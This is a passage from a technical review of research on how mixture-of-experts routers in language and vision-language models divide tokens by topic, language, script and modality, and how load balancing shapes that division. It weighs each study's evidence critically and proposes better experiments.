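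The researchers also tested whether DeepSeek-V2-Lite depends on its committees by masking the committee in one layer and measuring accuracy on MMLU. In the three layers they highlight, accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the model left 36–38% of questions unanswered, up from 3%. Even on the questions it answered, it did worse than the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that masking broke the model's output more than it removed knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically compare these losses with the effect of masking random experts.

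In line with the evidence about grammar, the committee members receive words such as "the", "a", "in" and "which" across domains, while chemical symbols and financial jargon go to many different experts depending on context. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that committees handle grammar and reasoning and that the remaining experts supply subject knowledge. The routing supports the claim about grammar, but the claim about reasoning is more speculative because it rests largely on a few cue words and question marks.

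### Finding topics in the router's weights

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) report in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* that DeepSeek-R1, a very large reasoning model, routes tokens by meaning more than earlier models such as Mixtral did. Wang, Xu and colleagues cite the same work for the finding that routing aligns only weakly with human topic categories. Both findings can be true, because a router can respond to a word's meaning without having experts for law or medicine. DeepSeek-R1 differs from Mixtral in size, training and architecture, so the comparison can't show which of these made its routing more semantic.

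Marsili and colleagues looked for topic experts without running any text or images through the model. Their method, ExpertLens, applies the idea of the logit lens to the router. An expert scores highest for hidden states that point in the same direction as its row of router weights, $w_i$. Multiplying that row by the model's output matrix $U$ gives a score for every word or fragment in its vocabulary:

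$$z_i = U w_i$$

ExpertLens takes an expert's ten highest-scoring tokens and uses a language model to check whether each belongs to a given topic. If at least nine do, it labels the expert a specialist in that topic. Of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-VL, it labels 2,768 as specialists in mathematics, 1,103 in medicine and 1,290 in remote sensing.

The finding that 45% of the experts specialize in mathematics is hard to believe, and the labelling is noisy. Following its instructions, the judge counts digits and mathematical symbols as mathematics. The researchers also found that it labelled "ness" as medical and "wards" as remote sensing. The medical and remote-sensing sets reportedly share about 280 experts, slightly more than the 230 or so expected by chance. To be in both sets, an expert needs at least eight tokens that the judge assigned to both topics. Few words belong to both medicine and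 remote sensing, so many of these labels are probably mistakes.

The labels still predict routing to some extent. In layer 18, medical, mathematical and remote-sensing datasets mostly favour the matching experts, though the match is weaker for mathematics in text. The pattern holds broadly in other layers.

Marsili and colleagues then used the labels for fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. They trained Qwen3-VL on mathematics, then medicine, then remote sensing, each time updating only the experts ExpertLens had chosen and the router, attention and output weights. This changed 21.7–47.0% of the model's parameters. For comparison, they also ran the training with the whole model updated, and with the same number of randomly chosen experts updated.

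| Experts updated | Mathematics | Medicine | Remote sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.8% | 53.6% | 51.6% |
| Chosen by ExpertLens | 64.6% | 53.7% | 51.9% |
| Random, same number | 60.8% | 52.0% | 51.3% |

The figures are accuracies at the end of each topic's training. Matching full fine-tuning shows that a model can learn a topic without changing every expert. The comparison with random experts is a better test of whether the labels matter, and there the labelled experts lead by 3.8 points in mathematics, 1.7 in medicine and 0.6 in remote sensing.

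The mathematics result is puzzling and makes it doubtful that the mathematics labels identify the right experts. A random set drawn only from experts that ExpertLens had not selected did as well as the set it selected. A random set drawn from all experts, nearly half of which ExpertLens would have selected, did worse than either. In medicine and remote sensing, the unselected experts did worse than the selected ones, as expected if the labels are correct.

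Much of the improvement also comes from outside the experts. In a separate test of which parts to train, updating only the chosen experts gave 52.2% in mathematics, and also updating the router weights raised this to 63.4%. The fine-tuning experiments therefore provide modest evidence for topic experts in a vision-language model, and little evidence about text alone.

### Training experts to divide by topic

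Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) show in *EMO* that training can make experts divide more clearly by topic. They trained two models with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens. Each has 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, one of which is always on. One model used standard training. The other, EMO, could use only a limited pool of experts for each document.

During training, EMO's router first computes its weights $p_t$ for all $T$ tokens in a document. It then averages them and keeps the $d$ experts with the highest averages:

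$$\mathcal{D} = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

Every token in the document must choose its experts from this pool. If the pool has 32 experts, a medical article can use any 32, but it can't send its prepositions to experts outside that set, even if other documents send theirs there. During training, the model gets no topic labels, and the pool size varies at random between documents so that the model learns to work with pools of many sizes.

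Balancing the load within a handful of documents would hinder the pools, much as ST-MoE suggests it hindered language experts in its model. The researchers therefore balanced the load over a much larger and more varied set of documents.

The two models divide their experts very differently. Wang, Bhagia and Min grouped tokens by how each model routed them and had an AI coding tool describe each group. The standard model's groups had descriptions such as "prepositions" and "definite articles", while EMO's included health and medicine, news reporting, and US politics.

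Researchers compared how the standard model and EMO route 24 topics, using 20 million web documents. They averaged the router weights for each topic and calculated the cosine similarity between topics. In the standard model, the similarity is above 0.6 for most pairs of topics, which still allows for some division by topic. EMO separates topics much more, especially in later layers, with similarities below 0.4.

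Topic structure also becomes clearer in later layers in both models, whereas Bandarkar and colleagues found it strongest in the middle layers. The choice of measure could explain this, because theirs corrects for falling entropy and the cosine does not. The models and texts also differ.

EMO can also work with only the experts for one topic. For each topic in MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, Wang, Bhagia and Min kept the most relevant experts and removed the rest.

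| Experts kept | Loss in EMO | Loss in the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

With all its experts, EMO scores slightly higher than the standard model on MMLU (42.8% versus 42.4%) but 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the other four test suites. The researchers describe the two as matched, though the results suggest that EMO performs slightly worse overall.

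NLLB-200 lost less than the standard model did, translating nearly as well with only a fifth of its experts, chosen by language. But many of NLLB-200's experts are redundant for every language, so this difference is weak evidence that language experts work better alone than topic experts do. A fair test would remove experts by language and by topic from the same model.

EMO's training forces the tokens in a document to share experts, but the router learns on its own which documents to group together. Because of this constraint, the result doesn't show what ordinary routers learn, only that a linear router can separate topics when training rewards consistency within a document. Documents also differ in format and source, so some of the expert pools may reflect the type of web page as well as its subject.

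### Which comparisons are like for like?

The studies hold different things fixed, and none compares topic with both language and modality.

| Comparison | What is the same | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Topic and language, Bandarkar and colleagues | models and divergence measure | translations for language, unrelated collections for topic |
| Topic and grammar, Marsili and colleagues | model and neighbour measure | measures hidden states, not routing |
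| Related and unrelated objects, Marsili and colleagues | model, image collection and routing measure | visual similarity |
| Exam subjects and language groups, Wang, Xu and colleagues | model and committee rule | exam questions for topic, web text for language |
| EMO and the standard model, Wang, Bhagia and Min | architecture, data and routing measure | the training method, as intended |

The last comparison is the cleanest, but it concerns what training can do and doesn't establish whether experts divide more clearly by topic or by language. Bandarkar and colleagues provide the best available evidence on that question. It supports a weaker division by topic than by language across the whole model, though not necessarily in the middle layers.

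The evidence that experts divide more clearly by modality than by topic is less direct. No study of the three vision-language models reports how much routing differs between medical and mathematical text, or between medical scans and aerial photographs, so we can't compare those differences with the one between images and text. The object experiment shows that subject matter affects routing within images, but not how large that effect is compared with the difference between images and text.

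A better experiment would vary topic and language independently. Global-MMLU, a translation of MMLU that Bandarkar and colleagues used to test their steering method, contains the same questions in many languages. Running its law and medicine questions through one model in both French and English would show how much routing changes with topic and how much with language, while keeping the exam format fixed.

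## Is the router reading language, or script and vocabulary?

In the first layers, routers probably respond mostly to vocabulary. In the middle layers, they respond to something that stays the same when the words, and even the script, change. In the last layers, language, script and the choice of the next word vary together, and the experiments so far don't separate them.

Languages use different tokens, so a router that sorted tokens by identity alone would still send French and Japanese to different experts. Its logs would appear to show experts divided by language.

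### How vocabulary can look like language

Let $v$ be a token type, meaning one entry in the model's vocabulary, such as "the" or "ing". The share of language $\ell$'s selections that go to expert $e$ is

$$P(e \mid \ell) = \sum_v P(v \mid \ell)\, P(e \mid v, \ell)$$

The first factor is how common the token is in the language. The second is how often the router picks expert $e$ for that token when it occurs in that language. If the second factor is the same in every language, the router sorts by token alone, and routing differs between languages only because their token frequencies differ. The strong division between French and Japanese in the earlier four-expert example could arise this way if 80% of French tokens belonged to types that go to the first two experts and 80% of Japanese tokens belonged to types that go to the other two.

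But sorting by token separates languages only if tokens from the same language tend to share experts. In ST-MoE, English "for" and French "pour" went to the same expert because they have the same function.

Some of this sorting happens without training the router. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* measured, in a small English–German model, how much the choice of expert reveals about a word's grammatical category. The trained router scored 0.115 in the layer where the effect was strongest. A router frozen at its random starting weights scored 0.027, compared with 0.002 for random routing. Even an untrained router tends to send tokens with different vectors to different experts.

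Tokens that two languages share can be used to test whether the router responds to language itself. These include digits, punctuation marks and words that happen to be spelled the same. For example, "die" is a verb in English and an article in German. If a router sends it to different experts in the two languages, the token's identity can't be the reason.

### A router that mostly ignored context

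The best-known evidence for sorting by token comes from *OpenMoE* (2024), which describes a family of open models with 32 experts per layer. The paper plots which experts received different kinds of text, mostly for the third mixture-of-experts layer, because there were no significant differences between layers.

The router spread text from different sources, such as code and books, almost evenly over the experts, and did the same with the programming languages Assembly, BlitzMax, Java and Python. It separated natural languages more clearly. On parallel transcripts of TED talks in 12 languages, it sent both simplified and traditional Chinese more often to experts 5 and 16, and both Japanese and Korean more often to expert 14.

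The builders then followed individual tokens. The tokens "ed" and "an" each went to the same few experts whatever the context, even though "ed" can end "preferred" or "led" and "an" can be a word or the start of "another". Similar tokens also went to the same expert. "Can", "will" and "would" were among the tokens sent most often to expert 31, and "have", "has" and "had" among those sent most often to expert 30. Expert 21, which seemed to specialize in code and mathematics, mainly received "=", "and" and line breaks, all common in both.

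This would explain why natural languages divided among experts and programming languages did not. In OpenMoE's tokenizer, different natural languages usually have different tokens, whereas programming languages share most of their punctuation, digits and English words. It doesn't fully explain why Japanese and Korean favoured the same expert, since they are normally written in different scripts. Perhaps the model represented their tokens similarly because it had seen little of either language.

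OpenMoE was also a weak model. Its 8-billion-parameter version answered about 26% of questions correctly on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. But its builders also found the same insensitivity to context in DeepSeek-MoE, though not in Mixtral. They suspect that Mixtral's developers made its experts by copying the feed-forward networks of a trained dense model, which had learned to represent context before the routers began to train.

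### The same token in different contexts

Studies of newer models have found much more sensitivity to context. Wang and colleagues, who proved the bound on router scores, placed the word "apple" in everyday text and in text about coding, and logged which experts gpt-oss-20b selected. The two sets of experts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later layers. They expected this because an early hidden state is still close to the token's initial vector, and attention gradually adds information from the rest of the text.

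Punctuation shows a similar effect. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) traced 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, recording the top-ranked expert in each layer. Colons in Python type annotations, colons that introduce something, and colons in clock times followed visibly different paths. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, the word "bank" shared few experts between river and financial contexts even at the first step (a Jaccard similarity of 0.14), but this result is for one word in a model built for that paper.

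*Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) compares a Qwen model's routing at the step where it produces the marker that ends its answer. The marker is always the same, yet the routing is enough to identify which of ten competition mathematics problems the model has been working on. This is weaker evidence against sorting by token than it seems, because the model produces the marker while processing the token before it, and that token may differ between problems.

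The most careful comparison, *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), divides text into 18 groups and keeps only the token types that occur in all of them. This leaves 6 to 11 types, which cover 9–16% of token positions. Even for these tokens, different domains use different neurons within the experts. Token identity accounts for some of the neurons that domains share, and context accounts for much of the rest. The study did not measure the router's choices, and it compared domains instead of languages, but its method would suit languages well because it holds the vocabulary fixed.

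OpenMoE's finding therefore seems to describe the first layers of current models reasonably well, but not the later ones.

### Same language, different script

Parallel text removes differences in meaning but not in vocabulary, since a translation replaces almost every token. A high divergence could therefore come from either language or vocabulary. A low divergence is more informative. English and French sentences share few tokens, yet the middle layers of most models that Bandarkar and colleagues tested send them to similar experts. The routers in those layers can't be sorting mainly by token, unless they group tokens from different languages by meaning or function, as ST-MoE did.

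To separate language from script, the useful pairs are related languages in different scripts and unrelated languages in the same one.

| Languages compared | Related | Same script | Routing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard and romanized Arabic | same language | no | close in the middle layers | Bandarkar and colleagues |
| Bengali and Assamese | closely | yes | close in the middle layers | Bandarkar and colleagues |
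| Bengali and French | distantly | no | further apart in the middle layers | Bandarkar and colleagues |
| Yoruba and French | no | yes | apart in the last decoder layer | NLLB |
| Arabic and Persian | no | yes | fairly close over the whole model | LOLA |
| Chinese and Japanese | no | partly | close in the last layer | Chen and colleagues |
| Japanese and Korean | not closely | no | same favourite expert | *OpenMoE* |

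Neither script nor language family alone can explain this table. Shared vocabulary would explain several rows, since Persian has borrowed many words from Arabic, and Japanese from Chinese.

Arabic is the exception. Its standard and romanized forms have no letters in common, so they share almost no tokens apart from digits and punctuation. Yet Bandarkar and colleagues found that routing for the two forms diverges much less in the middle layers than routing for Bengali and French, or for Odia and Serbian. All three pairs differ in script, so a difference in script can't explain why the Arabic pair diverges less. Bengali and Assamese are a less useful comparison because they share a script and are closely related.

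The researchers give no figures for the Arabic result, and their "unrelated" pairs are distant relatives, since all four languages are Indo-European. Models also handle Odia relatively poorly, and languages that a model handles poorly tend to diverge more from others. It would be more useful to compare romanized Arabic with another language in the Latin alphabet, such as Swahili. If those two were as close as the two forms of Arabic, script would matter as much as language.

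*MixtureKit* (2025) trained one expert on Egyptian Arabic in Arabic script and another on the same dialect in Latin letters, then combined them in one model. Because the developers chose this split, it doesn't show whether a router would separate the scripts on its own.

### Sentences that mix two languages

Code-switching, the mixing of two languages within a sentence, offers another way to separate vocabulary from grammar. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares factual questions in four versions: fully English, fully in another language, English grammar with some foreign words, and foreign grammar with some English words. An example of the third version is an English question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, with the title in Korean.

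One study logged the routing in Phi-3.5-MoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for questions written in English, in one of nine other languages, and in a mix of English and that language. For each version of a question, the study counted how often the router selected each expert in a layer, then used cosine similarity to compare the mixed versions with the two unmixed ones. Mixed questions with English grammar were routed more like the English version, and those with foreign grammar more like the foreign version. This suggests that routers follow the language that supplies the grammar.

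However, a router that looked only at individual tokens could produce the same pattern. Questions with English grammar also contain more English tokens, an average of 59% compared with 40% for questions with foreign grammar. A router that sent every English token to one expert and every other token to a second would therefore use the first expert more for questions with English grammar.

| Grammar of the question | English tokens | Similarity to the English version | Similarity to the foreign version |
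|---|---|---|---|
| English | 59% | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Foreign | 40% | 0.55 | 0.83 |

This router knows nothing about grammar, yet its routing appears to follow it.

Park and colleagues recognized the problem and repeated the comparison with questions in which 40–60% of the tokens were English. The effect of grammar remained, but this check covered hidden states in two dense models, not routing. In another test of hidden states, they kept the words the same and changed their order. The language of the words determined which unmixed version the hidden state was closer to, and grammar affected only how much closer it was. Since routers take hidden states as input, routing probably depends on both grammar and vocabulary, but more on vocabulary.

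Script matters too. The researchers took 96 mixed Hindi–English questions and rewrote the Hindi words in Latin letters. In Aya-Expanse-8B, a dense model, this more than tripled the effect of grammar on the hidden states, from 1.08 with the original Devanagari script to 3.74, although the language and content stayed the same.

### Do vision experts respond to pictures or to characters?

Image tokens don't come from a vocabulary, so the question for modality is whether vision-exclusive experts respond to a picture's content or to its input format. The ASCII-art test by Ge and colleagues gives the model the same drawing either as typed characters or as an image, which is the visual equivalent of rewriting a text in another script.

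Shuffling the typed characters barely changed the routing, so Ge and colleagues concluded that these experts respond to runs of characters that aren't language, not to the shapes the characters form.

The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Qwen3-VL can hardly read shapes from typed characters. Choosing between four answers, it identified 31.7% of the typed drawings, where guessing gives 25%. It identified 60.7% of the same drawings as images, and 99.7% of the subjects from captions. Shuffling therefore removes a shape that the model had mostly failed to recognize, and doesn't show whether the experts would respond to one it could recognize. Shuffling the characters before converting the drawings into images would be a better test, since the model recognizes many of the intact images.

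The typed drawings also show that token identity matters in vision-language models. When a drawing's characters are shuffled, they still go to much the same experts. Some text may reach a "vision" expert because it is full of slashes and dashes.

### Early, middle and late layers

Vocabulary is the simplest explanation for why early layers send different languages to different experts. Hidden states there still depend mostly on the token itself, and "apple" goes to much the same experts in different contexts. Differences in vocabulary could produce all of the early divergence between languages, though this remains an inference until someone compares how tokens shared by several languages are routed in each.

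Vocabulary can't be the main influence on routing in the middle layers, because translations with few tokens in common go to similar experts. The remaining routing differences in these layers seem to reflect how closely languages are related and how well the model handles them. The routing of Romanized Arabic suggests that relatedness matters even across scripts.

The late layers are the hardest to interpret. The model is choosing its next token there, so the hidden state has to specify both a language and a script. Evidence from dense models suggests that these are partly separate. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 900 sentences in Hindi and Arabic, each in its usual script and in Latin letters. A linear classifier could hardly tell the scripts apart in early layers but did so almost perfectly in late ones. The poor early result is odd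 because the scripts share almost no tokens, and it may reflect how the researchers trained the classifier.

Gurgurov and colleagues then added a single vector to the hidden states in each layer, which switched the model's output from one script to the other while largely preserving the meaning. Vectors derived from Hindi and Arabic also turned Russian, Greek and Thai output into Latin letters, so they capture the difference between Latin and other scripts more than they capture any one language. A linear router could respond to that difference directly. If it does, some of the apparent division by language in late layers is a division by script.

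An experiment that varied language and script independently could settle much of this. The 900 sentences already exist in Hindi and Arabic, each in its own script and in Latin letters. Researchers could run them through a mixture-of-experts model and, in every layer, compare the divergence between the two forms of Hindi with the divergence between romanized Hindi and romanized Arabic. A larger divergence between the two forms of Hindi would mean that script and vocabulary matter more than language, and a smaller one would mean the opposite. Repeating the comparison on only the tokens that both romanized languages use would show how much of the division remains when vocabulary is the same. The model would have to understand the romanized text about as well as the original, because poor comprehension alone can raise the divergence.

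## Why do routers separate languages and modalities?

Routers separate languages and modalities for two main reasons. First, the hidden states of different languages are far enough apart for a linear router to distinguish them one token at a time, and those of images and text are even farther apart. Second, load balancing affects how many experts each group uses. It can suppress or increase this separation, depending on which tokens are balanced together during training.

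Whether a router responds to language itself or only to script and vocabulary, the distance between hidden states matters because the router gets all of this information from the hidden state.

### Routing follows the hidden states

A linear router has to give similar scores to tokens with similar hidden states, so Wang and colleagues conclude that specialization comes from how a model arranges its hidden states, not from the router. Similar hidden states are sufficient for similar routing but not necessary, because very different hidden states can also get similar scores. Wang and colleagues claim in their abstract that they are both necessary and sufficient.

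The pattern extends to whole passages. Wang and colleagues averaged the hidden states in each of 100 passages of web text and 100 passages of mathematical text. Passages with more similar averages used the experts more similarly. Pairs of one web passage and one mathematical passage tended to have less similar hidden states, which would explain why web text and mathematics go to different experts.

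However, routers don't respond equally to every difference. According to the same study, trained routers respond mainly to the directions along which hidden states vary most. When the researchers shuffled or reversed the words of a text, its hidden states matched those directions less well, and the router's weights became more even. Differences in language and modality occur throughout a model's training data, so they probably account for some of these directions, but this is an inference.

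Subject matter can have little influence on which experts a router chooses. Wang and colleagues ran 60 language models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems through three mixture-of-experts models and compared the most-used experts. Solutions to the same problem by different language models had an overlap of about 60%, no more than solutions to different problems by the same language model.

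In late layers, routing may depend more on what the model is about to write than on what it has read. The last layers of gpt-oss-20b sent a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon to the same experts, but used different experts for the two once the model began to answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that the prompts shared experts because gpt-oss opens its answers with much the same tokens whatever the question, and the late hidden states already reflect that opening. If so, this supports the earlier explanation that the last layers divide by language because they have to produce words in a particular language.

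### Why the size of the gap matters

A made-up example shows why a router can separate languages more easily than topics. Suppose that the hidden states of each group scatter around a centre, and that single tokens have a standard deviation of 1 along the line between two centres. The scatter is normal and the groups are equally large, so the best dividing point is halfway between the centres. If the centres are a distance $d$ apart and each decision uses the average of $n$ independent tokens, the share of wrong decisions is

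$$\Phi\left(-\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let two languages be 3 apart and two topics 0.5 apart.

| Groups | Distance between centres | Tokens averaged | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 3 | 1 | 6.7% |
| Topics | 0.5 | 1 | 40% |
| Topics | 0.5 | 10 | 21% |
| Topics | 0.5 | 100 | 0.6% |

With one expert on each side of the dividing point and one token per decision, the Jensen-Shannon divergence would be 0.65 bits for the languages and 0.03 bits for the topics.

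A reader can easily name the topic of a 100-word passage because many weak clues add up. A router chooses experts for each token separately, using only that token's hidden state, so it benefits from the other tokens only to the extent that attention has already mixed their information into that state. Tokens in a real passage also resemble one another, so averaging them helps less than it does in the table.

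This could explain why Bandarkar and colleagues found that topic affects routing most in the middle layers, since attention has gathered context by then. It may also explain why EMO, whose training averages the router's weights over a whole document, divides its experts so clearly by topic.

The distances in the example are invented to show how a difference in distance would affect routing. They don't measure how far apart languages and topics are in any real model.

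### How far apart are images and text?

Most of the evidence for a gap between images and text is indirect. In the three vision-language models that Ge and colleagues tested, routing differs between images and text in every layer. The hidden states must therefore differ there too, but the routing doesn't show by how much.

Marsili and colleagues used t-SNE, a method that puts similar vectors close together, to make a two-dimensional map of hidden states and router weights from layer 18 of Qwen3-VL. The hidden states came from 1,500 image patches and 1,500 text tokens from each of six datasets. The image patches formed tight groups by subject, while the text tokens were more spread out. The router's weights lay mostly near the image patches, which fits the model's large surplus of image-leaning experts. However, t-SNE distorts long distances, so the map doesn't measure the gap either.

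The gap between text and images presumably begins at the input, since text vectors come from a table with one entry per token and image vectors come from a separate encoder.

### Why training would use the gap

A gap between the two groups makes separation possible, but it doesn't explain why training would send them to different experts. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) study this question in *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, using a problem simple enough to analyse mathematically.

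The data fall into $K$ clusters, and each input consists of several small vectors called patches. One patch identifies the cluster. Another encodes the yes-or-no answer in a form specific to that cluster. A third looks like an answer from a different cluster but matches the correct answer only half the time. The remaining patches are noise.

A network that scores each patch separately and adds up the scores can't distinguish the answer from an equally strong decoy. The decoy is wrong for half of the inputs, and the network must misclassify at least a quarter of those, so its accuracy can't exceed 87.5%, however large it is. A mixture of experts can do better because the router can use the patch that identifies the cluster, so each expert has to handle only one kind of answer.

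Chen, Deng and colleagues prove that ordinary training finds this solution if the experts are nonlinear, as they are in language models. The router starts with all its weights at zero, so at first it spreads inputs almost evenly. The experts start with different random weights, and each improves fastest on the cluster its weights happen to suit. The router then learns to send each cluster to the experts that handle it well. Eventually every cluster has at least one expert of its own, and errors almost disappear.

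In a simulation with four clusters and eight experts, the nonlinear mixture reached 99.5% accuracy, compared with 79.5% for a single nonlinear network. A mixture of linear experts reached 93.0%, and each expert received a nearly even mix of clusters. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) proves a similar result, in which the experts also diverge slightly before the router learns the clusters. However, its proof relies on reinitializing the experts after the router has learned, which normal training does not do.

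The benefit depends on the data having clusters that need different processing. Chen, Deng and colleagues also tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Using a mixture of experts made almost no difference to accuracy in naming the class (95.3% compared with 95.5% for a single network), but it raised accuracy in detecting whether a photograph had been rotated from 88.2% to 92.6%. Frogs and ships, for example, formed separate clusters in the rotation task, and the signs of rotation may differ between them.

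They also trained four experts and a router to classify English, French and Russian texts as positive or negative. A pretrained multilingual model first turned each text into a single vector. The training used no language labels, and the paper doesn't mention load balancing. The table shows the share of each language's test texts that the router sent to each expert.

| Language | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
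|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.4% | 9.4% | 7.5% | 79.7% |
| French | 58.7% | 8.3% | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| Russian | 4.6% | 52.3% | 42.9% | 0.2% |

The router separated English almost completely from French and Russian, which shared expert 3. Accuracy was 76.2%, compared with 74.1% for a single network. This was an easy case because the vectors already clustered by language, and each one summarized a whole text, so the router did not have to choose an expert for each token. The three languages also came from different collections, so differences in subject and style could have helped the router separate them.

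If the theory carries over to language models, a router should separate two languages where their tokens need different processing, and separate them little where the same processing works for both. That would fit the strong division in the outer layers and the weak one in the middle. But the proofs concern small networks and artificial data, and they leave out attention and load balancing.

### Balancing over a few sequences

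ST-MoE attributes the lack of language experts in its encoder to load balancing, because training balanced the experts within groups of only a few sequences. A smaller group is more likely to contain a single language, and balancing then spreads that language's tokens across the experts.

Suppose a router gives French tokens weights of 0.88 and 0.12 on two experts, and Japanese tokens the reverse. In a pool with equal amounts of French and Japanese, the average weights are already even at 0.5 each, so the balancing loss doesn't push the router to change them. In a pool of only French, the averages are 0.88 and 0.12, and the loss pushes the router to even them out.

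Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this. They write each hidden state in a pool as a part $\mu$ that all the tokens share plus a part $\xi_i$ that is specific to the token:

$$h_i = \mu + \xi_i$$

Making the balancing loss nearly as small as possible requires

$$P\mu \approx c\,\mathbf{1}$$

where $P$ is the router's matrix, $c$ is a number and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The shared part then adds the same amount to every expert's score, so it has no effect on which experts the router selects. In a French-only pool, $\mu$ includes whatever marks the tokens as French, and balancing teaches the router to ignore it. In a mixed pool, the difference between French and Japanese belongs to $\xi_i$, and the router can use it. The proof assumes small router scores and considers the balancing loss alone, whereas real training also rewards accurate prediction.

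The strength of this pressure depends on the weight that training gives to the balancing loss. In the earlier example of 32 languages with one expert each, balancing over four sequences in different languages gave a loss of 8 instead of 1. *ST-MoE* (2022) multiplies this loss by 0.01, so dividing the experts by language would add 0.07 to the training loss for that layer. In one of its tests, a model with experts predicted text better than one without by 0.09 on the same scale. The penalty for a perfect division by language in one layer could therefore cancel most of the benefit of having experts.

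Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, tested the effect of the pool directly. They trained language models with 3.4, 15 and 43 billion parameters on multilingual, mathematical and general text. Standard training software computes the balancing loss separately on each processor, which holds only a few sequences at a time, often from one source. The researchers had the processors share their counts of how often each expert was selected, so the loss could cover up to 512 sequences.

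Models with small pools of experts used them almost identically for English literature, code and mathematics, and no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15. Models with large pools tended to use different experts for each kind of text, and many experts had selection frequencies above 0.2 for mathematics.

The models trained with large pools also show signs of a language division. Chinese chat data, legal text and literature shared many of their most-used experts despite their different subjects, and these experts hardly overlapped with those used most for code. We would expect this pattern if language mattered more than topic, although the three Chinese collections also share a script and much of their vocabulary.

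A large pool differs from a small one in both size and variety. To separate the effects of these two differences, Qiu and colleagues also computed balance over a random sample of tokens from all the processors, which was as small as one processor's pool but as varied as the whole batch. They compared perplexity (lower is better) in the 3.4-billion-parameter model after two lengths of training.

| Tokens balanced together | Perplexity after 120 billion tokens | Perplexity after 400 billion tokens |
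|---|---|---|
| A few whole sequences | 8.167 | 7.383 |
| 512 whole sequences | 8.038 | 7.198 |
| A small random sample from all processors | 8.041 | 7.214 |

The small random sample worked almost as well as 512 sequences, so variety accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Weakening the balancing loss did not have the same effect. With small pools, cutting its weight to an eighth lowered perplexity only from 8.167 to 8.159. Balancing with a learned bias instead of a loss also worked much better over a large pool, with a perplexity of 8.080 compared with 8.521.

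The effect sets in early. Switching from pools of two sequences to pools of 512 after the first tenth of training lowered perplexity from 7.383 to 7.283, but using the larger pools throughout gave 7.199. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gap to routers settling on their choices early in training.

These experiments make ST-MoE's explanation more plausible but don't quite confirm it. The direct comparison between small and large pools covers different kinds of text, not different languages, and the table measures how well the models predict text, not how much their experts specialize. ST-MoE had also found that balancing over a large pool usually made its model worse. The results may disagree because Qiu and colleagues' models process every token no matter how crowded an expert becomes, so a temporary imbalance does less harm.

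The geometry of the hidden states may also help explain why ST-MoE did not develop language experts. Elbayad and colleagues suggest that the late encoder layers of their translation model route source languages similarly because the hidden states in those layers have become largely independent of language. If the same happened in ST-MoE's encoder, a larger pool of experts would not have produced language experts in its late layers.

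### Balancing and vision-exclusive experts

In Kimi-VL, by contrast, balancing appears to increase the number of vision experts. Kimi-VL adds a learned bias to each expert's score when it selects experts, both during and after training. Ge and colleagues set these biases to zero in the finished model.

| Measure in Kimi-VL | With bias | Without bias |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-exclusive experts | 144 | 53 |
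| Effective experts per layer for images | 55 of 64 | 31 of 64 |
| Share of image selections that go to each layer's eight busiest experts for images | 27% | 54% |

No test result differed by more than 5 points with and without the bias, which is within the noise for tests of about 120 questions. Of the 53 experts that were vision-exclusive without the bias, 40 were also vision-exclusive with it.

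The bias is the same for every token, so it doesn't itself favor images. It can still produce an image-only expert if image tokens, because of their hidden states, were already closer to selecting that expert. Suppose an expert's score falls 0.02 short of selection for a typical image token and 0.30 short for a typical text token. If the expert is underused, training might raise its bias by 0.05, which would bring in many image tokens but hardly any text.

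Ge and colleagues conclude that balancing creates most of Kimi-VL's vision-exclusive experts. Balancing does account for most of the count, but part of the drop after removing the balancing bias could come from their definition, which requires an expert to receive more than an even share of image selections. Without the bias, images concentrate on fewer experts, so fewer can meet that condition. Some experts that lost the label may still receive almost nothing but images, just fewer of them. The experiment also removed the bias from a model that had been trained with it, so it doesn't show how the experts would have divided if the model had been trained without balancing.

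Ge and colleagues tested in a second experiment whether vision-exclusive experts would switch to processing text when training no longer included images. They trained Qwen3-VL on text conversations for 1,200 steps, updating the router and small add-on matrices in every expert. Before this training, the 727 vision-exclusive experts received 2.7% of the expert selections for text, compared with 11.8% under an even split. The result depended on the balancing method.

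| Balancing during text-only training | Text selections that go to vision-exclusive experts | Prediction loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 0.874 |
| Auxiliary loss, weight 0.01 | 3.6% | 0.874 |
| Auxiliary loss, weight 0.1 | 4.5% | 0.876 |
| Learned bias, slow updates | 11.3% | 0.936 |
| Learned bias, fast updates | 9.9% | 0.934 |

The router sent large numbers of text tokens to the vision-exclusive experts only when a learned bias forced it to. An auxiliary loss competes with the prediction loss and changes the router's weights gradually, while a bias directly changes which experts are selected and keeps growing as long as an expert is underused. The auxiliary loss might have moved more text with more training steps. With the auxiliary loss weighted at 0.01, freezing the vision-exclusive experts did not change how much text reached them, so the shift came from the router and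 not from the experts adapting to text.

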